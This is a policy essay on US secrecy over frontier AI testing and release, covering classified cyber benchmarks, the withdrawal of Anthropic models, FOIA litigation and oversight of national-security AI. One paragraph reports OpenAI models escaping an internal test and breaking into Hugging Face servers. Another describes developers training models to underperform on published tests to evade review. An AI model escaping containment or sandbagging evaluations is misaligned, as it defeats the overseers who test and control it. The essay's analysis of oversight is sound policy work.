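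The statement did not mention a pause. Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the work (Constantin, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, 2026), but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering formal rules that might require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, give the agency the first look at important findings and limit what commercial users could do. On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but protecting the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies*, 2026).

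A request like this avoids most of the limits on formal secrecy. Officials do not have to show that the government owns the information or convince a judge that publication would cause immediate harm. Proving such harm would have been difficult here, because the government had judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Companies can refuse, but the government is their customer and controls their exports. The Supreme Court has held, most recently in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), that officials may persuade people not to speak but may not coerce them. No public evidence shows that the NSA threatened anyone. A company that agrees willingly is unlikely to sue, so a court may never examine the arrangement.

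Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer at MIT, objected to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure when users need time to protect themselves. But cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and no one can assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, also argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack.

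The companies' account supports Goldwasser's point about containment. If two American laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, a foreign laboratory could probably find them too, and a pause in the United States would not stop it. The case for delaying publication is stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027, and less well-funded organisations may take longer. Publishing a working attack before then could help criminals more than defenders.

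Giving the NSA the first look would create a further problem, because the agency could use a weakness to spy on foreign governments until someone fixed it. Outside cryptographers could not tell whether it was delaying disclosure to protect the public or to keep the weakness available for spying.

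## What happened when the United States made its tests of frontier models secret?

In June 2026 President Trump told officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary process for examining the strongest models before release. By the end of the month the government had forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to restrict a third. Officials finished the rules for the voluntary process in about two months, then refused to publish them. They have good reasons to keep the test secret, but their reasons for withholding the rules are much weaker.

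### What the order says

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, covers the release of frontier models and gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

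The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording does not make clear whether the determination means choosing the threshold, designating particular models, or both. The order sets no deadline for the director's decision and gives developers no way to contest it.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect the company's secrets. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

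The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. A bank with early access could use a model to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals could find them with the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI previously chose the partners themselves, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

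Finally, Trump specified that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This clause is narrower than NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* suggests when it says the clause rules out "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The clause limits what officials can do under section 3, but another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

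### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

On 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide within 90 minutes, according to *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism in the United States. According to the same complaint, the government had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model.

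Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, gives two reasons for the directive. Officials were concerned about technologies essential to national security, and they disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The government at first allowed only trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, without saying who they were or how it had chosen them. It lifted all the controls on 30 June.

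On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that it limited the release at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

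Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the directive as part of that feud. Timothy Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the treatment of GPT-5.6 settled whether the government had singled Anthropic out. It does show that Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But Anthropic received a binding directive about models already on the market, whereas OpenAI received a request about a model it had not yet launched, so the feud could still explain why Anthropic was treated more harshly.

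In July the government became more involved in early access to new models. On 14 July it announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The government did not name the participating companies or publish their terms. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest models early. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

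### Rules that only the participants could read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the framework was finished. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework was not. The official still declined to describe it, saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the other companies allowed to know the details. The largest developers therefore knew the rules for their own models, while smaller competitors and most customers did not.

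Protect Democracy filed freedom of information requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text and legal basis, the terms for participating companies, and the partners' names and how officials chose them, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group does not oppose testing, and Allen (2026) writes on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that frontier models should be "rigorously tested for safety and security".

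The White House science office soon released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus published images of some of them, with almost everything redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little beyond the names of two senior officials who took part in the discussions. On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint court filing with the government.

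On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite the agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to supply an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

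- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A draft of the executive order from 24 May is the only record that the government cited on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

Officials sent the first of these messages five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were approving partners before they had finished writing the rules. The government said the names came from "confidential customer lists" submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, which suggests that companies proposed customers and officials approved them. Protect Democracy had asked for the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, but the index includes none, so either no such document exists or the agencies did not find it.

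The government cited several exemptions to withhold the framework. One was for classified information, which also conflicts with what the official said in August. Officials may have classified the document later, which the rules allow, or the August statement may have been wrong. If only a few lines reveal something classified, the government could have released the rest, but it said that no part could be separated. In its letter, the government predicted "grave damage to national security", a phrase that matches none of the three official levels of classification. A judge could settle the matter by reading seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

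### Is this a licensing system?

Critics with different politics say that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Other companies had also seen what happened to Anthropic, so OpenAI had reason to treat a request as mandatory.

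This description fits June and early July. Under the export controls, Anthropic needed an actual licence to serve foreign users, and OpenAI held back its broad launch until the administration was satisfied. But the controls lasted 18 days and OpenAI's limited release about 12, and both began before officials had finished the framework. The emails show that the government was still clearing early users in mid-September, but not whether it was still delaying public releases. Both companies complied, so outsiders cannot tell what would happen to one that refused.

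If this arrangement is a licensing system, it lacks the features that normally make one fair. No statute expressly creates it, and Trump's order explicitly does not. The standard is not public. Anthropic received a directive that it could have tried to challenge, though Congress has exempted export decisions from most court review. OpenAI received only a request, so it had no formal decision to appeal. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government.

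Organisations that want early access to the models are worse off than the developers. A hospital that did not become a trusted partner could not find out why, or what it would have to change to qualify. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no reliable way to find out if it did.

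The weak legal basis also limits the government. A developer with no federal contracts could decline to take part, and officials would need some other power to act against it. The Just Security commentary on the order therefore advises asking why companies would agree to voluntary rules and how the rules might empower both industry and the White House. Large developers gain a say in choosing the partners and learn the rules before their rivals do, so their consent is poor evidence that the process is fair to anyone else.

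Few of the critics object to the government testing dangerous models. Transformer notes that Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let presidents temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights even considers the new benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Their demands would require the government to publish rules, which raises the question of how much it can publish safely.

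### Which parts need to stay secret?

The best argument for keeping the test exercises secret is that a hacking test measures skill only if the model has not already seen the answers. If the NSA published its exercises, people would post solutions online and developers would collect them, perhaps by accident, in the training data for their next models. A high score might then reflect memory instead of an ability to break into unfamiliar networks. A developer that wanted to avoid the government's review could also train its model to do badly on the published exercises.

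The threshold is also sensitive. Suppose the NSA designated any model that could take over a certain kind of network without human help. If that rule were published, a foreign laboratory would learn that American officials thought this was achievable, and perhaps that a model had already come close. Each designation would then confirm that a particular company had built such a model. The NSA's exercises may also include unfixed software flaws, which attackers could use if the flaws became public.

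These arguments do not apply to the procedure. Knowing how many days the NSA had to reach a decision, or which official would hear a complaint, would not help a developer raise its model's score. Protect Democracy says it asked only for material of this kind. If the framework quotes a classified threshold, officials could remove that line and publish the rest.

Trusted partners are a harder case because a public list of the banks and power companies with early access would show foreign spies where they might steal a model, and developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their customers' names private. But publishing a criterion for choosing partners, such as a preference for operators of water systems, would not reveal which operators had been accepted.

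Developers also need to know roughly when the process applies to them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should be classified, but suggests that officials publish a simple threshold based on computing power or capability. A company below the threshold could plan its launch without waiting for the NSA. Some developers would try to stay just under it, so officials would have to keep revising it and would still need the secret tests for models near it.

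In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. Protect Democracy argues that such researchers cannot tell whether the government's process tests for this kind of security failure. An account of a past attack is easier to publish than a test still in use, but the government could name the broad dangers it tests for without revealing any individual test.

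### A check on the NSA

Secret tests can still have an outside examiner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mainly criticises the order for having the NSA director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. The director designs the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, but nobody outside these agencies checks the final decision.

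The NSA could wrongly designate a model and needlessly delay its developer, or miss a dangerous one that the developer might then release without safeguards. Companies also cannot tell whether the NSA is treating them and their competitors alike. The Federation worries that some will decide volunteering is not worth the trouble, leaving the government unable to test the models that concern it most.

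Its remedy is to give the testing to research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their staff already do classified work. The agencies would still write the benchmark, and developers would give a centre access to their models. The centre would run the tests in a secure facility, keep full records and send the agencies a classified report on whether the model exceeded the threshold for each standard, fell short of it or gave an unclear result. The NSA director would then decide.

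This is based on the FedRAMP scheme for cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a product and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the centres would need $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, but it calls these planning figures and says the Pentagon would have to produce a firm estimate.

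This would make technical mistakes easier to catch, and an NSA director who overruled a centre would have to do so against a written record. But the centres would depend on funding from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the AI companies, as the Federation stresses, but not fully independent of the agencies whose benchmark they were using. Their reports would be classified, so the public would not learn of a disagreement unless someone with access could disclose it.

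The Federation's second proposal, which would do more for outsiders, is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to invite public comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 without clear membership rules, is a warning. Most of its first members were large technology and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. The Federation wanted the criteria published before officials chose any partners, but when its memo appeared on 9 October, the government had already been clearing partners for more than three months.

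### What Britain has published

The British government has shown that some results of hacking tests can be made public. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which describes tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

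The institute also published the conditions that made the task easier. It had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. Readers can consider these conditions when judging how dangerous the models are. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified test, a developer might face a month's delay without learning why.

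Public results also let people compare models. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series that OpenAI held back in June, never succeeded on the British network. The model might still have been dangerous to weaker networks, so this result does not prove that the American government was wrong to ask for a limited release. But the government has published no test results to support its request, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was proportionate.

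American officials publish some hacking results too. In July the institute and its American counterpart jointly published the assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open model. An attacker who reads that a model can break into a simulated network for less than $200 learns that the method is cheap, but not how to break into any particular company.

The British example is weaker evidence about tests done before a model's release. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market when the institute published its results, so foreign laboratories could have measured its abilities themselves. Results for an unreleased model could reveal something they did not know. The NSA may also test models against copies of real government systems, whose weaknesses it could not safely describe. The institute also chooses what to publish, so readers do not know which results it has kept back, or what GCHQ may have contributed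 to them.

The American framework could also affect British testing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished rules stop developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If they do, the British institute might have to wait until an American model goes on sale before testing it, and British banks and hospitals would lose the warning an earlier test could give them.

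## Can legislatures, courts and inspectors oversee classified AI?

American inspectors general, congressional committees and some judges are allowed to read secret files, so in principle they can check classified AI. But they often have no way to know that an agency used it, and few have staff who could test a model. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the most detailed rules on how national security agencies should limit and record their use of AI. Members of Congress have proposed partial replacements. In the Netherlands, reviewers can already search the intelligence services' own systems.

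### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, calls the use of AI in national security work a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an essay that preceded her 2025 book of the same name. Much of the work is hidden from the public because it is secret, and even an AI model's programmers generally cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. An overseer with a security clearance can see the secret work but still faces the problem of explaining the model's answers.

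Overseers usually want to know whether an action was lawful, whether it was wise, who was responsible and how officials justify it. Deeks argues that AI makes these questions harder to answer. If a model recommends the wrong target, for example, the fault could lie with the developer, the office that supplied the data or the officer who accepted the recommendation. She worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even when officials act in good faith, and she thinks outsiders with different aims can help correct both.

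AI is less different from human judgement than the "black box" metaphor suggests. Nobody can see inside an analyst's mind either, and an analyst under questioning may misremember or lie. Investigators can rerun a model with slightly different documents to see what changes its answer, provided the agency kept the prompt, the documents and the same version of the model. Their ability to examine a model therefore depends partly on record-keeping, which Congress can require by law.

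### Who would catch a mistaken report?

Suppose an analyst at an American intelligence agency asks a model to summarise several thousand intercepted messages. Two men in the messages share a name, and the summary wrongly links one of them, an engineer, to the other's payments to an armed group. The analyst checks a few messages, misses the error and includes the claim in a report that does not mention AI. Officials put the engineer on a watchlist, and the FBI asks for permission to monitor his business partner in the United States.

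An agency lawyer might review the report before anyone acts on it. The lawyer would see a plausible claim with intelligence behind it. They would need to know that a model had made the link, and how often the model confuses people with similar names. Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal institute, reviews Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). She reports Deeks's warning that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind national security algorithms, especially when contractors do the training. Deeks wants lawyers involved earlier, when an agency is still deciding whether to use a model for a task. A lawyer could then insist that an analyst read every original message behind a claim about a named person.

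An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could go further by collecting the prompt and the messages and interviewing the analyst. But inspectors usually start from a complaint or a planned audit, and nobody has complained about this report. If the agency had since replaced the model, inspectors might not be able to reproduce the mistake.

Inspectors are only partly independent. The Director of National Intelligence can stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must tell the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies in January 2025. A House bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general the same law enforcement powers as inspectors in cabinet departments, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits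 and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, argues that such powers could have exposed past intelligence abuses sooner. They would help inspectors pursue officials who destroy evidence, but wouldn't help them find honest mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Deeks points out that legislators will not necessarily know whether officials used AI to produce an important report, so they may not know which failures to investigate. Even if the congressional intelligence committees receive the report, they might have no reason to question it. Deeks also thinks that many legislators will have little interest in overseeing AI, because both parties regard it as essential to competition with China. The committees would need labels on reports produced with AI, a duty on agencies to disclose serious errors, and staff who understand the technology.

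Legislators cannot even reliably track intelligence spending. According to the House bill, a "significant" amount of the intelligence budget does not appear in the documents agencies send to the committees. Agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, but the bill found that only one part of the intelligence community had ever received a clean audit.

The FBI's request would go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret and usually hear only from the government. The mistaken link would appear to them as a statement in a sworn application. Deeks expects the court to ask about a model's training data and error rates, but Patel doubts it would unless Congress required the government to supply that information. The court can appoint outside advisers with security clearances, including technical experts, but a judge would first have to know that the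 application raised a technical question.

The court has approved surveillance based on faulty information before. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four, and finding the problems required an inspector with access to the underlying files.

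An ordinary court would probably never hear about the engineer. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government would intercept their messages. The business partner would have a better chance of challenging the surveillance if prosecutors used it in a criminal trial, because they would have to disclose that it had taken place. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon because it knew exactly what officials had done to it, but the targets of secret intelligence work rarely have that knowledge.

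The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret. The Supreme Court set out the modern form of this privilege in 1953, when it let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash. The Court accepted the government's claim without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

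### What Biden required in 2024

In October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which directed agencies to adopt AI quickly and to manage its risks. A companion framework, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), contained the working rules.

The framework banned agencies from using AI in nine ways. They could not, for instance, use it to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, make the final decision on an asylum claim, or remove humans from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. They also could not distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader.

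That last ban nearly covers the mistaken report, but the analyst checked some of the messages, so the agency could argue that the report did not rest "solely" on AI. A broader rule in the framework would have covered the report. It presumed that a use was "high impact" if AI significantly influenced whether officials classed someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect that person's liberty or safety.

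Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to do the following:

- weigh its benefits against its risks, and not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks that remained;
- check the quality of its data, or get a description from the supplier if the agency could not see the data;
- test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it;
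- train its operators, including in how the system tends to fail and how to avoid relying on it too much.

A test on people with similar names might have exposed the weakness before the analyst used the model. Agencies then had to keep monitoring the system and give staff a way to report problems.

The framework also required agencies to produce records for overseers. Each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year and send the list to the president's national security adviser. Its privacy and civil liberties officials, or similar overseers, had to report on their work at least once a year and publish as much of each report as secrecy allowed. Chief AI officers could waive the safeguards for up to a year at a time, but departments had to publish the number of waivers.

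All of this depended on the executive branch checking itself. The chief AI officer who policed an agency's AI was also supposed to promote it, and agencies did not have to share the list of uses with Congress or the public. Agencies had 180 days to start following the safeguards. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office, so there was little time to see whether the framework worked under the administration that wrote it.

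### What Trump kept and what he dropped

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It keeps the general principles of human responsibility, testing and respect for the law, but drops most of the specific duties or leaves them for officials to write later.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine specific uses | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
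| Riskier uses | A list of uses presumed to be high impact | No list |
| Safeguards before use | Risk assessment, realistic tests and, where practicable, an outside evaluation | Testing required, with standard methods to follow |
| Records | Annual lists of uses, annual oversight reports and public waiver counts | Reporting rules left to a later policy |
| Responsibility | Agency heads, chief AI officers, governance boards and civil liberties officials | Commanders and agency heads |
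| Whistleblowers | Agencies had to clarify how staff could report concerns about AI | Not mentioned |

EPIC objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights. It is also alarmed that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the Constitution and many privacy laws protect noncitizens in the United States too. The memorandum also requires agencies to respect the Constitution, and a president cannot remove constitutional rights by memorandum. But the wording could still mislead officials deciding whose data to protect.

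In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" in the memo and approves of making commanders answerable for AI. He adds that this works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should write the ban on unlawful surveillance and the main safeguards into law.

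Horowitz is right about the principles, but overseers work from documents. In 2025, an inspector could ask an agency for its list of high-impact systems and compare it with what the agency was doing. NSPM-11 does not require agencies to keep such a list. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum's civil liberties commitments among the clearest in American AI policy, but finds no dedicated mechanism for enforcing them.

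A later policy could fill much of this gap. Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue rules for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. These rules were to follow those for civilian agencies where appropriate. The government does not appear to have published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials finished the rules or whether agencies still have to keep lists.

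### Where civilian AI law stops

The European Union's AI Act is much stricter than either American memorandum, but Article 2(3) exempts purely military, defence and national security uses. It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a private contractor working only for an intelligence service.

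Whether the Act applies depends on the software's purpose. It covers a face recognition system that a police force uses to find burglars, which may need risk management, logs and human oversight, but not a copy that an intelligence service uses only to find foreign spies. A company that sells one product for both purposes must comply with the Act for the civilian version. The intelligence service must also comply if it later lends its system to the police to investigate ordinary crime.

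European intelligence services still have to obey national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had approved the interception. A court could apply similar reasoning to AI that searches intercepted messages, but it would rule years after the AI was used. The AI Act requires checks before a high-risk system goes into use.

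American rules have a similar boundary. The White House budget office's guidance on AI does not cover national security systems, and it is hard to tell which systems fall into that category. A 2024 article on Just Security warned that the legal definition is broad enough to cover uses from military targeting to immigration enforcement, and urged the government to make agencies justify each exemption they claim. Even public disclosures can leave out AI. The FBI's published privacy assessment of the system it uses to process tips from the public did not mention that the system uses AI.

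### British, Dutch and Canadian reviewers

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. The committee can examine the spending, policies and administration of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and some past operations of significant national interest. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

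The committee could ask GCHQ whether its analysts label AI-written passages, but the committee's small staff could not easily check many reports. Britain leaves closer inspection to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a team of inspectors and a panel of technical advisers. Other judges in the same office must approve the most intrusive warrants. A separate tribunal hears complaints from people who think the services have spied on them. They do not have to prove first that they were spied on, a requirement that defeats many American lawsuits.

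Dutch reviewers have more direct access. The CTIVD, the committee that reviews the intelligence and security services, can search the services' computer systems itself instead of waiting for officials to select documents. It publishes its findings and puts secret details in a separate annex. In 2022 it reported on the automated tools the services use to search public and commercial data, and concluded that the law provided too few safeguards for them. Another independent body must approve many intrusive powers before the services use them. Since July 2024 a temporary law has let the CTIVD order the services to stop some unlawful cyber operations.

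A reviewer at the Dutch CTIVD could take a sample of finished reports, trace each claim back to the original messages and find the confusion between the two men without a tip. The services would still need to have recorded which passages came from a model. The CTIVD is also small, so it would never sample most reports.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can see almost all classified information except cabinet secrets, has begun examining AI directly. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) was still in progress in December 2025. The review covers the use of AI across security and intelligence work, so it could find weaknesses that an investigation of one operation would miss.

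### What a whistleblower can report

Another analyst might notice the mistake but fail to persuade a supervisor to correct it. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. Urgent concerns include serious or flagrant problems, breaches of the law and false statements to Congress, but not disagreements about policy, such as a belief that AI has no place in watchlisting. A single honest error might not qualify, but evidence that managers knew a model regularly mistook one person for another and kept using it probably would.

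The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an employee's complaint seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

That procedure gives the executive branch opportunities to delay. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine from the committees, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers had decided that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" under the law. The committees received the complaint about a month after the inspector general forwarded it to the director.

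The main Senate intelligence bill for 2027 would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers security instructions within seven days of learning that they intend to contact the committees, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The deadline would remove one possible delay, but in August the bill was awaiting a vote by the full Senate.

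Agencies cannot legally take away whistleblowers' clearances or otherwise punish them for disclosures that follow the rules. If an agency does so anyway, intelligence employees generally cannot sue and have to rely on inspectors general and review panels. Someone who gives the same classified information to a journalist has no such protection.

Engineers at AI companies may notice a problem before the agency does. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report security flaws or serious dangers to regulators or Congress. An engineer reporting classified information would still have to use a secure channel. The bill would therefore help more with exposing flaws in a commercial model an agency had bought than with exposing how the agency used it.

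### A law for high-risk uses

Deeks looks mainly to Congress for a remedy. She proposes a framework statute, which sets the procedure for a whole class of decisions instead of ruling on each one. Her model is the law on covert action, under which the president must approve each secret operation in writing and the government must inform the intelligence committees. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that Deeks suggested in a March 2026 lecture that presidents should similarly have to sign off on high-risk uses of AI. She prefers procedural rules because legislators find them easier to agree on than substantive limits.

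Her plan includes one firm limit, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. She would also create a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, so that legislators would not depend on agencies to explain the agencies' own systems.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would do something similar for the Pentagon. The department would have to designate certain uses as high-consequence, including support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with outside effects and autonomous weapons. Before it could deploy AI for one of these uses, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system, reviewed its legality and arranged to keep logs that investigators could use.

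The bill would require the Secretary to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment in each category of use or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards. The notice would have to name the accountable people and summarise the tests. Suppliers of frontier models would have 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days to report worrying behaviour such as deception. The department would then have a week to tell Congress.

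Patel considers reports to Congress better than the current position but doubts that the older reporting models fit AI. A covert operation or a troop deployment is a distinct event, but a system that helps commanders on a battlefield may run day and night and produce thousands of results. Congress would have to decide which ones it wanted to hear about. Patel also asks whether members need lists, case studies or simulations, and whether they or their staff could understand them.

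Gillibrand's bill partly answers this by requiring notice of categories and incidents rather than individual results. But once the Pentagon had notified Congress that it used AI to support targeting, it could apparently replace the model or use it in another war without sending a new notice. The committees would get an annual briefing, but a mistake could do a lot of damage between briefings. A duty to report major changes to a system would close this gap.

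The bill might not apply to the mistaken report at all. It covers the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, but not the CIA. It would also restrict the use of AI to analyse Americans inside the United States, but the engineer lives abroad, and officials put him on a watchlist rather than a target list.

### What Congress has already started

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its intelligence authorization bill by 14 votes to 3 in May (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to report novel uses of AI to the committees before agencies deploy them, and to review how agencies use AI in lethal targeting.

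*Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, describes one of his amendments as a requirement to mark "all outputs from an AI system". In the committee's own summary, the labels apply only to outputs that inform lethal targeting. For other intelligence, the bill only orders a review of labelling policies. The intelligence community's chief AI officer would conduct that review, but no law currently creates the post, and Federal News Network found it unclear whether anyone holds it.

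On 20 July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version, which would create the post by law. Under a law that combined the two bills and extended the labels to all finished intelligence, the analyst would have had to mark the claim about the engineer. A lawyer or judge who saw the mark could have asked for the original messages.

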